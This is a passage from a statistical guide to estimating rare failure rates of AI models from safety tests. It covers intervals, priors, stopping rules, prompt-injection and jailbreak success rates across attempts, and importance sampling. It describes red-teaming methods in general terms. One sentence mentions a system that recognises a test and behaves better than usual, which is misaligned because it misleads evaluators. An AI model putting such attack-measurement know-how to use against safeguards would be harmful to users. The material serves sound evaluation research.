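|observed rate − *p*| = 1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*]

| Method | No failures in 100 | One failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|
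| Normal approximation | 0% to 0% | −0.95% to 2.95% |
| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 0.18% to 5.4% |
| Exact (two-sided) | 0% to 3.6% | 0.025% to 5.4% |

The Wilson interval is a good general choice, but its lower end is unreliable after a single failure. Brown and colleagues found that in large tests its coverage falls to 83.8% when the true rate is 0.1765 ÷ *n*, or about 0.18% for 100 trials. If the true rate is just below the lower end in the table, every test with at least one failure gives an interval entirely above the true rate, and about 16% of tests have at least one failure. Brown and colleagues suggest replacing the lower end after one failure with 0.051 ÷ *n*, which is 0.051% for 100 trials.

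The error matters when someone compares the result with a limit. If the limit is 0.1%, the Wilson interval for one failure in 100 trials lies entirely above it, which suggests a violation, even though a system exactly at the limit would fail at least once in 9.5% of 100-trial tests. The exact interval includes 0.1%, so it doesn't settle whether the system exceeds the limit.

### Add what was known before the test

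A confidence interval uses only the test result, but a tester often knows something about the likely failure rate beforehand. Bayesian methods combine the two. The beta distribution that described differences between inputs can also describe uncertainty about the average failure rate, and the updating rule is the same. If the prior is Beta(*a*, *b*), one failure in *n* trials changes it to Beta(*a* + 1, *b* + *n* − 1). The new mean is

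(*a* + 1) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *n*)

A uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After one failure in 100 trials, the updated distribution has a mean of 2 ÷ 102, or about 2%, with 95% of the probability between 0.24% and 5.4%. Unlike a confidence interval, this range has a 95% chance of containing the rate, but only for someone who accepts the prior.

Now suppose the tester starts with Beta(1, 9999), which has a mean of 0.01%. The same failure raises the mean only to 2 ÷ 10,100, or about 0.02%. This prior is equivalent to 10,000 earlier trials with one failure, so the 100 new trials change the estimate mainly by adding a second failure.

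The prior's weight matters as much as its mean. Beta(0.01, 99.99) also has a mean of 0.01%, but it carries the weight of only 100 trials, so the same failure raises the mean to 0.5%.

| Prior | Mean before the test | After no failures in 100 | After one failure in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Beta(0.01, 99.99) | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.5% |
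| Beta(1, 9999) | 0.01% | 0.0099% | 0.0198% |

Statisticians often use either of the first two priors when they want the prior to have little influence on the result. Winkler and colleagues point out that such priors give different results when a test has no failures, as the third column shows. The relative difference is smaller after one failure. Both priors also assign a 50% probability to the system failing more than half the time, which is implausible for a model that has passed earlier tests.

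### Who chooses the prior

One failure in 100 can lead to an estimate of 2% or 0.02%, depending on which prior in the table is used. A developer who wants to release a model has a reason to prefer the lower figure. Bowyer and colleagues avoid this problem by using uniform priors, so only the benchmark results determine the error bars. They warn that an informative prior can be arbitrary and introduce bias, although a well-founded one makes the range narrower.

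Winkler and colleagues take the opposite view, that an analyst should use everything known about the rate and report the full distribution. They ask for two numbers, the expected rate and a value that the rate has a 95% chance of being below. For the contrast agent, they use the old agent's risk of 0.15% as the mean and five times that risk as the upper value, which gives a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected risk is 0.022%. If one patient had reacted, it would have been 0.53%.

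A tester could use results from an earlier version of the model in the same way, but they are weak evidence if that version had different training or safeguards. In that case, the prior should carry less weight than the number of earlier trials would otherwise justify.

Choosing a high false-positive rate to be safe can also make a real problem look less likely. When Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, the test had already given about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.023% on its false-positive rate. With that cautious bound, the chance that she had the disorder was under 2%. Winkler and colleagues instead used the negative results to update a prior based on medical advice, and the resulting mean gave a chance of 5.3%. A tester who assumes the highest plausible false-alarm rate for a judge would dismiss real failures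 in the same way.

Whoever relies on the result should have the final say over the prior, because they bear the consequences if it is wrong. A developer can propose a prior, but should state it before the test and show the data behind it. The test report should then include the exact interval, which needs no prior, and the results under at least one sceptical prior.

It also helps to give the tipping point, the prior at which the conclusion changes. Suppose the limit is 0.1%. With a prior of the form Beta(1, *b*), the expected rate after one failure in 100 is 2 ÷ (101 + *b*), which falls below 0.1% only if *b* is more than 1,899. To justify such a prior, the developer would need earlier evidence at least as good as one failure in 1,900 relevant trials. Readers can judge that claim more easily than a curve.

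The tester should also check whether the result was surprising under the prior. Under the developer's Beta(1, 9999) prior, the chance of any failures in 100 trials is only 1%, so a failure is a reason to doubt the prior. A tester can account for this doubt before testing by giving, say, 5% of the weight to a uniform prior. After one failure in 100 trials, the expected rate is then about 0.12%, six times the 0.02% expected under the developer's prior alone.

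### Test the rate against a limit

Suppose the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 trials. A system exactly at the limit has just under a 1% chance of failing at least once in 100 trials, and any system below the limit has a lower chance. One failure in 100 trials is therefore enough to reject the hypothesis that the system meets the limit, at the usual 5% significance level and just barely at 1%. The exact interval leads to the same conclusion because it starts at 0.025%, 2.5 times the limit. As Bowyer and colleagues explain, a test rejects a value exactly when the corresponding interval excludes it.

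Rejection supports the claim that the failure rate in the tested population is above 1 in 10,000. It doesn't show by how much, because the interval still includes both 0.03% and 5%. The claim also depends on accurate scoring, so someone has to confirm the failure first. If the tester ran many separate tests and reported only the one that failed, the 1% figure no longer applies.

A 1% significance level also doesn't mean there is a 99% chance that the system breaks the limit. Suppose that 99 systems out of 100 are exactly at the limit and the other fails in 1% of trials. One failure in 100 trials is 37 times as likely for the system that breaks the limit, but 99 times as many systems are at the limit. After the failure, the probability that the tested system is the one that breaks the limit is 37 ÷ (37 + 99), or about 27%.

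Showing that a system meets the limit is much harder than showing that it doesn't. No failures in 100 trials gives an upper bound of 2.95%, almost 300 times the limit. To bring that bound down to 1 in 10,000, the tester would need 29,956 trials without a failure.

*AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, applies this burden of proof by passing an agent only if the lower end of the interval for its pass rate reaches the required threshold. With the exact interval, an agent below the threshold has at most a preset chance of passing by luck. The proof of that limit doesn't cover the Wilson interval, which *AgentAssay* uses in practice. Using the Wilson interval does little harm to pass verdicts after one failure or none, because the upper ends of the two intervals for the failure rate are almost equal. A rule for failing an agent would use the lower end of the failure-rate interval,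 where the Wilson interval excludes low rates too readily after one failure.

### A clean result compared with one failure

When failures are very rare, a tester learns more from a failure than from a clean result. In July 2026, Kaur showed that the reverse can be true when failures are less rare. She compared the two results for a test of 520 trials, the size of the AdvBench set of harmful requests. She chose the hypotheses that the failure rate is *p* and that it is half of *p*, because safety reports often claim to have halved a rate.

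The likelihood ratios for the higher rate against the lower one are

no failures: [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ

one failure: 2 × [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ⁻¹

The 2 appears because each trial is twice as likely to fail under the higher rate. The bracket is below 1 because each pass slightly favors the lower rate. The table converts Kaur's results from bits to likelihood ratios.

| Higher rate *p* | Expected failures at *p* | After no failures | After one failure |
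|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 2.6 | 3.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 0.052 | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when *p* is about 0.693 ÷ *n* (0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2), or 0.133% for 520 trials. At this value of *p*, a clean result favors the lower rate by 1.4 to 1, and one failure favors the higher rate by the same factor. The failure is stronger evidence when *p* is smaller, but the clean result is stronger when *p* is larger, because a system with the higher rate would probably have failed.

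At twice the crossing rate, about 0.27%, one failure doesn't favor either rate. The higher rate predicts an average of 1.4 failures and the lower rate 0.7, but the probability of exactly one failure is about 35% under both. Above 0.27%, one failure favors the lower rate, as in the earlier comparison of 1% with 0.5%, because the higher rate predicts too many failures.

These results depend heavily on the choice of hypotheses. At any value of *p*, replacing a clean result with one failure multiplies the odds on the higher rate by about 2, because one rate is twice the other. If the hypotheses were 0.1% and 0.001%, the factor would be about 100. One failure in 520 would then favor the higher rate by 60 to 1, whereas a clean result would favor the lower one by only 1.7 to 1. Kaur's crossing therefore helps in judging whether a developer has halved a failure rate. It doesn't show that a clean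 result is generally better evidence than a failure, and it can't replace a comparison with a limit.

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a clean result that favors the lower rate by 100 to 1, which takes 915 trials if *p* is 1%, but 92,097 if *p* is 0.01%. With a maximum of 100,000 trials, a clean result can't even double the odds on the lower rate if *p* is below about 1 in 72,000.

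### How differently a procedure performs on safe and unsafe systems

More trials are not the only way to get stronger evidence. Kaur argues that the value of a red-team procedure depends on how differently it performs on safe and unsafe systems. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one attempt succeeds against an unsafe system and *q*₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the likelihood ratio for the unsafe system is

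[(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ

Suppose an expert red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A campaign that doesn't break the system is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable as if it is unsafe. Now suppose that, on a fixed set of prompts, an unsafe system fails 0.1% of trials and an acceptable one fails 0.05%. It would take about 4,400 trials without a failure to provide as much evidence as that one campaign.

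A second kind of campaign might also break 90% of unsafe systems, but break 85% of acceptable ones too. Five unsuccessful campaigns of this kind favor the acceptable system by only 7.6 to 1, which is weaker evidence than one unsuccessful campaign of the first kind. Both kinds have the same 90% attack success rate on unsafe systems, so that rate can't show which is more informative.

The same reasoning applies to a successful attack, with a likelihood ratio of *q*₁ ÷ *q*₀. A success favors the unsafe system by 9 to 1 in the first kind of campaign, but by only 1.06 to 1 in the second. If a procedure breaks nearly every system, a success proves that this system can fail but is only weak evidence that it is worse than an acceptable one.

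Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and the real ones are difficult to measure. To estimate *q*₁, testers need a positive control, a reference model they know can produce the harm. Kaur says laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the resulting success rate. Estimating *q*₀ is harder, because testers need a model they already know to be acceptable. If they can only put an upper bound on *q*₀, they can still calculate the minimum strength of the evidence from an unsuccessful campaign. Even a good estimate of *q*₁ may be too high for the system under test if that system recognizes the test and behaves better than usual.

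### A lower bound without sampling error

All the ranges so far come from counting failures, so they could miss the true rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the per-input failure rate of a single prompt. This bound avoids that risk because it is calculated from the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens.

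The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a search finds several different harmful answers, the total probability of a harmful answer is at least the sum of their probabilities. The search doesn't have to be random or complete for this to hold, and finding more harmful answers can only raise this lower bound.

Nazeri and colleagues treat the possible answers as a tree that branches at every token. They compare the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, and use the difference to guide the search toward harmful branches. When the beginning of an answer is harmful, the search stops there and counts the probability of the whole branch as harmful, assuming that no later text can undo the harm.

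In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was asked about the ingredients of an explosive. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answers, so the exact interval for the failure rate ran from zero to about 5%. With the same budget of 1,000 tokens, the search established a lower bound of up to 6 in 10 million. For a question about robbing a bank, the best lower bound was 1.3 in a million. The bounds for Microsoft's Phi-4 were much smaller, at most about 3 in 100 trillion.

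The small budget made sampling look weaker than it needs to be. For Phi-4, the exact interval had an upper end of about 26%, which corresponds to only about 12 sampled answers. The search does have an advantage for very rare failures, though. At a rate of 6 in 10 million, sampling would need more than a million answers on average to find one failure.

A tester who has the token probabilities can also apply this method to an isolated failure. The probability of the harmful answer is a lower bound on that input's failure rate. If each token had a probability of 0.8, an answer that becomes harmful after 10 tokens gives a bound of 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. If the harm appears only after 50 tokens, the bound is about 1 in 70,000. Failures may still be common when the bound is very low, because the model may be able to express the same harmful content in millions of other ways.

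The bound is mathematically certain, but it depends on the judge, which in three of the four experiments was a short list of words. In one of these, an answer counted as harmful if it named certain networking software, even if it also warned against illegal use. The bound also requires accurate token probabilities, which Fu and colleagues found can shift slightly between runs. Developers of closed models may not provide those probabilities.

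Nazeri and colleagues tested only single prompts on small open models, and their search provides no new upper bound. For the explosives question, the failure rate could still be anywhere from less than one in a million to about one in 20.

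## Correct for how the failure was found

The ranges in the last section are valid only if the tester draws inputs at random and fixes the number of trials beforehand. But a tester may stop as soon as something goes wrong, pick the worst of several hundred results, or reword a request until the model complies. A failure found in these ways is weaker or different evidence about the failure rate.

Suppose one model fails in 1 of every 10,000 trials and another fails in 1 of every 100. A random sample of 100 trials would find at least one failure 1% of the time for the first model and 63% of the time for the second, so finding a failure favors the higher rate by 64 to 1. A failure that a skilled red team found after a week of searching would be much weaker evidence for the higher rate if the team would have broken either model almost every time, as in Kaur's argument about procedures.

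### Stopping at the first failure

Suppose a tester runs random inputs one at a time and stops at the first failure, on trial *N*. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling, and *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) traces it to a 1945 paper by Haldane. The obvious estimate of the failure rate, 1 ÷ *N*, is too high on average.

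The chance that the first failure comes on trial *n* is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. To get the average estimate, multiply each possible value of 1 ÷ *n* by its chance and add up the results:

average of 1 ÷ *N* = *p* × [1 + (1 − *p*) ÷ 2 + (1 − *p*)² ÷ 3 + …]

Multiplying the bracket by (1 − *p*) turns it into the standard series for −ln *p*, so

average of 1 ÷ *N* = −*p* ln *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

At a true rate of 1%, this is 0.01 × 4.605 ÷ 0.99, or 4.65%. The bias grows as failures get rarer. The average estimate is about seven times the true rate at 1 in 1,000 and nine times at 1 in 10,000.

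Most of the excess comes from early failures. If the true failure rate is 1%, one test in 100 fails on the first trial and gives an estimate of 100%. About a tenth of tests end within ten trials, but they contribute about 60% of the average estimate. The median test stops at trial 69 and gives a much closer estimate of 1.4%.

An unbiased estimate exists, but it is useless here. If the tester stops at the *r*-th failure instead of the first, the standard unbiased estimate is

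(*r* − 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)

With *r* = 1, this is zero whenever the first failure comes after trial one. If it comes on trial one, the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, and the estimate has to be 100%. No other choice is unbiased. If *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on are the estimates for a first failure on trial 1, 2, 3 and so on, their average has to equal *p*:

*p* × [*t*₁ + *t*₂(1 − *p*) + *t*₃(1 − *p*)² + …] = *p*

The bracket must therefore equal 1 at every value of *p*, which is possible only if *t*₁ is 1 and all the others are 0. At a true rate of 1%, 1% of tests then give an estimate of 100% and the rest give zero. The average is right, but the estimates of zero must be wrong, because every one of these tests found a failure.

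Whether an estimate is unbiased also depends on the scale, such as the rate or its logarithm. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) uses the same stopping rule to estimate the logarithm of a probability. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (2024) gives DeGroot's general 1959 formula for such estimates. If the first failure comes on trial 100, the formula gives −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/99), or −5.18, which corresponds to a rate of 0.56%. The same 100 trials therefore give an unbiased estimate of zero for the rate and an unbiased estimate equivalent to 0.56% for its logarithm, so lack of bias is a poor reason to choose either.

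It is better to keep testing after the first failure. A tester who stops at the tenth failure can estimate the failure rate as 9 ÷ (*N* − 1), where *N* is the number of trials run. This estimate is unbiased and never zero. At a failure rate of 1%, reaching the tenth failure takes 1,000 trials on average. According to *Estimation of a probability in inverse binomial sampling* (2010), DeGroot showed that the only efficient plans for unbiased estimates are those that set either the number of trials or the number of failures in advance.

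### The same likelihood, two different intervals

The likelihood is the probability of the observed result, treated as a function of the unknown rate. If the first failure comes on trial 100, the likelihood is *p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹. For one failure in a fixed test of 100 trials, it is 100*p*(1 − *p*)⁹⁹, because the failure could have come on any of the 100 trials. The factor of 100 doesn't involve *p*, so it cancels when the tester compares two rates. In both cases, the result is 4.1 times as probable at a rate of 1% as at 0.1%.

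A Bayesian therefore reaches the same conclusion under both plans. With a uniform prior, the updated mean is about 2% either way. On this view, the trials contain all the evidence, and what the tester would have done after different results is irrelevant.

A frequentist interval does depend on what else could have happened. For a fixed test, the exact interval runs from 0.025% to 5.4%, as before. For a test that stops at the first failure, the lower end is the same, but the upper end is the rate at which a first failure on trial 100 or later has a 2.5% chance. That requires 99 passes in a row:

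(1 − *p*)⁹⁹ = 0.025

This gives 3.7%. The two plans can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a developer wants to show that the rate is below 4%. If the rate were exactly 4%, a fixed test would produce at most one failure 8.7% of the time, so the result isn't significant at the 5% level. Under the stopping plan, the first failure would come this late or later only 1.8% of the time, so the result is significant.

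Bayesians find it absurd that identical results should lead to different verdicts. Frequentists answer that a confidence level bounds how often the whole procedure goes wrong, and the stopping rule is part of the procedure. A tester who repeats an ordinary 5% significance test after every trial, and stops once it gives the desired answer, will eventually reject a limit that the system exactly meets. After a single failure, the difference matters little in practice, because 3.7% and 5.4% would rarely call for different decisions. Readers can do either calculation if the report gives the trial number and the stopping rule.

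The Bayesian argument requires that someone reports all the trials. Suppose ten teams each run 100 trials on a model with a failure rate of 0.1%, and only teams that find a failure publish. Each team has a 9.5% chance of finding a failure, but there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A reader who sees only the published results will overestimate the failure rate, whether they use Bayesian or frequentist methods.

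### Many tests at once

A single team can produce the same effect. Suppose a developer tests 200 categories of harm with 100 trials each, and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 in every category. Each category has about a 1% chance of showing a failure, so about two will, and there is an 86% chance that at least one will. The developer might then report that the model has a problem in these two categories, with an observed failure rate of 1%, which is 100 times the true rate.

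Taken alone, one failure in 100 trials is enough to reject a limit of 1 in 10,000, as the previous section showed, but not when the developer picked the category because it failed. The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, which gives 0.025% here. One failure in a category has a probability of 1%, so it is no longer enough to reject the limit. Two failures in the same category would be enough, since their probability is 0.005%. The total is also still reliable, and two failures in 20,000 trials is exactly 1 in 10,000.

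The developer can solve the problem more directly with a fresh confirmation sample, by drawing 1,000 new inputs from each of the two flagged categories and counting only the new results. If a category's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that none of the new trials fails. If the true rate is 1%, about ten will fail, and the chance of none is 0.004%. The new results played no part in flagging the category, so the selection doesn't bias their failure rate. This rate will usually be lower than the one first observed, for the same reason that the rate falls when failed inputs are rerun.

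The new inputs have to come from the whole category, because rerunning the input that failed would measure the failure rate on that input alone. Retesting the two categories takes 2,000 trials, whereas running 1,000 in every category would take 200,000. But retesting only two doesn't show that the other 198 are free of failures. A category with a true failure rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of showing no failures in its first 100 trials, and would then not be retested.

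Searching for the best attack involves the same kind of selection. Suppose a red team tries 100 different wordings on the same 50 requests, and each wording has a true success rate of 5%. The most successful wording will probably work on at least seven requests, or 14%. On new requests, it would work about 5% of the time. A fair measure of its success rate therefore needs requests that were not used to choose it.

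### One attempt, many attempts and attacks that ever work

Red teams usually summarize their results as an attack success rate, but that term can mean several different quantities. Suppose a team tries ten attacks 20 times each. One attack succeeds ten times, another succeeds once, and the other eight always fail.

- One attempt succeeds 5.5% of the time on average (11 of 200). For the best attack, the figure is 50%.
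- Success within *k* attempts depends on who is attacking. If the observed rates are accurate, someone who picks one of the ten attacks at random and tries it five times has about a 12% chance of at least one success. Someone who knows which attack is best has a 97% chance.
- The share of attacks that ever worked is 20% (two of ten). This figure can only rise as the team tries each attack more often.

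Developers have begun to publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, especially for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, and Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) includes some for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column of the table shows the success rate over several attempts that the single-attempt rate would imply if every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed.

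| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | over 99.9% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than independence predicts because some targets fail easily and others rarely do. A beta distribution with *a* = 1 and *b* = 20.3 roughly matches the first two figures for Opus 4.5, but it predicts 83% within 100 attempts, while the measured rate is 63%. Some targets may resist every attack in the set, or later attempts may be too similar to earlier ones. Either way, applying a formula to the rate for one attempt can't give the risk from 100.

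The setting matters at least as much. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts.

Comparing models also requires the same number of attempts on each. With 15 attempts, Schneier gives a success rate of 20.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.0% on Claude Opus 5, a tenfold difference. Comparing the 15-attempt rate on Claude Opus 5 with the single-attempt rate on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 3.1%, would hide most of that difference.

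The ranking of two attacks can depend on the number of attempts. An attack with a 5% chance per attempt on every request succeeds on 5% of requests at the first attempt and on 54% within 15. An attack that always works on 10% of requests and never on the rest stays at 10% no matter how many attempts it gets. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1 mini, the attack that was weaker at one attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack led another by 64% to 32% under the original rules but trailed it by 16% to 66% when both had at most five responses per request. The new rules also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

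An adaptive search, in which each message builds on the last reply, counts as a single trial however many messages it takes. To find out how often it succeeds, the red team has to repeat the whole search.

### When attack success rates are comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), argues that published comparisons of attack success rates often fail to support their conclusions. It sets two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. For example, a medical trial would not compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately measures its underlying quantity.

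Their main example of incoherence is a comparison by Huang and colleagues on the model Llama 2 13B. Huang's team reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own attack and 0.31 for an older one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective. But the new attack had 392 outputs per request in which to succeed, and the older one had only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success per output would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The new attack might still be better, but we can't tell from these two rates.

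Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often repetition succeeds without an attack. They sent 160 unmodified requests from a study by Chu and colleagues to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 attacks in Chu's study had an 88% success rate on the same model, with roughly as many attempts. The five-point gap is only approximate, because the two experiments used different judges and Chouldechova's team set the temperature to 2, far higher than most users would. The small gap is still a good reason to give the unmodified request as many attempts as the attack.

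A comparison that meets the first condition can still fail the second if the requests aren't harmful. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Chu and colleagues found the highest success rate, over 80%, in the political activities category. Chouldechova's team checked that category's ten requests against OpenAI's policy and judged that only one would clearly violate it if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable.

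Judge errors can also differ between systems. In one of the paper's worked examples, two systems have the same true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But the judge makes more false alarms on one system, which raises its measured rate to 60%, and misses more successes on the other, which lowers its measured rate to 46%.

### Noise in the published rates

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that common test sets have only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that researchers often use a subset of 40 or 50. Even when an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Small choices in the software add to this uncertainty. For one attack on one model, success rates ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable setups that included a system prompt.

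Beyer and colleagues also object to comparing attacks that get one try with attacks that get many. The judge's false alarms build up over many tries, just as they do over reruns, so Beyer's team wants researchers to allow for these errors and check some outputs by hand.

Random variation in the judge can also have a large effect on the measured success rate. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked the judge for ten verdicts instead of one and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. They didn't fall at all when the judge's temperature was zero, so the drop came from the judge, not the attacks. The researchers conclude that a single verdict overstates success. That may be true of borderline answers, but requiring ten out of ten also discards real failures. A judge that recognizes a harmful answer 98% of the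 time will do so ten times in a row only 82% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing case. They argue that small test sets are cheap and let academic groups try more ideas, that 50 requests are enough to demonstrate a large effect, and that research on image generation advanced quickly despite flawed metrics. This fairly defends using small tests to find out whether a new attack works at all. It doesn't help someone deciding whether a system fails in 1 of 1,000 uses or 1 of 10,000, because that difference is far smaller than the noise in a small test.

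### What a found attack means

People who dismiss a successful attack because no ordinary user would write such a message are often right about the average failure rate in ordinary use. If a red team tries 10,000 wordings and finds one that works, it has shown that the system can fail. But 1 in 10,000 isn't an estimate of the failure rate for ordinary messages, because the team chose the wordings to cause failures. Chouldechova and colleagues accept red-teaming as an "existence proof" that a system can fail, but criticize people who turn the results into rates and compare them.

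But attackers can reuse and share a wording that works, so only the first attacker has to try the 9,999 that fail. For misuse, the relevant measures are how often the found attack succeeds on new requests and how long it keeps working, since a developer may block the wording once it is known. Providers may also notice someone who sends many similar requests, as Beyer's team points out, so an attack that needs 1,000 tries is less practical than one that needs two.

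Both views are right about different populations, so a tester should report one failure rate from a random sample of ordinary uses and another from fresh trials of the attack that was found. An average of the two would not describe the risk in either population.

A search that finds nothing is just as hard to generalize. Willison (2026) warns that 6,000 failed prompt injection attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05% on the attack success rate, but only for further attempts of the same kind by similar people.

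### What a report of one failure must record

Readers can correct for a search only if they know what it involved. SecurityWeek reported that, in a recent dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic examined a researcher's examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from that model. Anthropic said the rest contained only general information that was already public. Such disputes are much easier to settle when a report includes the exact model version and the full outputs.

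*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* proposes a minimum record for attack experiments, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that testers should choose the number of attempts before they start. For a single failure, the report should give:

- the exact input and the full output, with the model version, system prompt and settings
- how the tester chose the input, whether by random draw, from a fixed list or by searching, and what the tester could see or change during the search
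- the number of trials before the failure, including retries and failed calls, and the number after it
- the rule for stopping, and whether the tester chose it in advance
- every other category, model and attack in the same round of testing, including those with no failures
- for an adaptive search, each message and reply in order, and how many separate searches the tester began
- the definition of a failure, the judge's version and instructions, and whether the same judge also guided the search
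- the results of the unmodified request with the same number of attempts
- the results of any reruns or confirmation sample, counted separately from the original failure

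## Estimate rates too low to count

Counting takes too many trials when failures are very rare. The relative precision of an observed rate depends on the expected number of failures (see the earlier formula for the margin of error). Reducing the standard error to 10% of the rate requires about 100 failures, or about 100 ÷ *p* trials at a failure rate of *p*. A rate of 1 in 1,000 requires about 100,000 trials, and a rate of 1 in a million requires about 100 million.

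Several newer methods are designed to need fewer trials by using extra information, such as the model's token probabilities or records of past use. Each depends on an assumption that the tester should check.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

The Llama 3.1 8B experiment described at the start was part of a larger one in which Angell and colleagues sent the same 313 requests to five models. They sampled 10,000 answers per request from each model at temperature 1, more than 15 million in total, and counted an answer as harmful if the StrongREJECT judge scored it at 0.75 or higher.

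| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most probable token at every step | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed the models' ranking. With few samples, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with more than 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more requests.

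False alarms build up here as they do over reruns, so a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe answers would make a model that never failed appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The judge seems to have done much better than this, because about 82% of the requests to Olmo had no flagged answer. That would be very unlikely if the judge wrongly flagged more than about 2 in 100,000 of Olmo's safe answers. If the judge was equally reliable on Llama's answers, most of the 74% reflects real failures.

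With 10,000 samples per request, the standard error is at most 10% of the failure rate only for requests that fail at least 1% of the time. If a request fails once in 10,000 samples, the exact 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0.00025% to 0.056%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a model's failure rate from the outputs of a different model that fails more often. Statisticians call the second model the proposal. The method has four steps:

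1. Sample *n* outputs from the proposal.
2. Score each output as a pass or a failure.
3. Give each failure a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.
4. Add up the weights of the failures and divide by *n*.

The weights correct for the proposal's higher failure rate. If a harmful output has probability *p* under the original model and *q* under the proposal, it appears in an average share *q* of the samples and adds *p* ÷ *q* each time. Its average contribution per sample is *q* × (*p* ÷ *q*) = *p*. Adding these contributions over all harmful outputs gives the original model's failure rate, so the estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the original model can.

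Suppose a model fails on an input once in 10,000 runs, and the proposal makes every harmful output 2,000 times more probable, so it fails in 20% of runs. Each failure then has a weight of 1 ÷ 2,000, or 0.0005. Out of 500 outputs from the proposal, about 100 fail:

estimated failure rate = 100 × 0.0005 ÷ 500 = 0.0001

The standard error is about 9% of the rate. Direct counting would need 1.25 million trials, 2,500 times as many, to be as precise.

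Real savings are much smaller, because no real proposal raises the probability of every failure by the same factor. Angell and colleagues built proposals by altering the tested models, and matched the results of direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The evidence is weaker at such low rates, because they compared their estimates with direct counts of 10,000 answers, which would contain only one failure on average, and they left out requests with no failures.

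### When the weights go wrong

A proposal can produce many failures and still miss the kind that matters most. Suppose a model can fail on an input either by answering plainly or by putting the answer in a story. The true failure rate is 0.01%, and the proposal rarely produces stories.

| Kind of failure | Rate in the original model | Rate in the proposal | Weight | Expected number in 500 samples |
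|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.004% | 20% | 0.0002 | 100 |
| Story | 0.006% | 0.02% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

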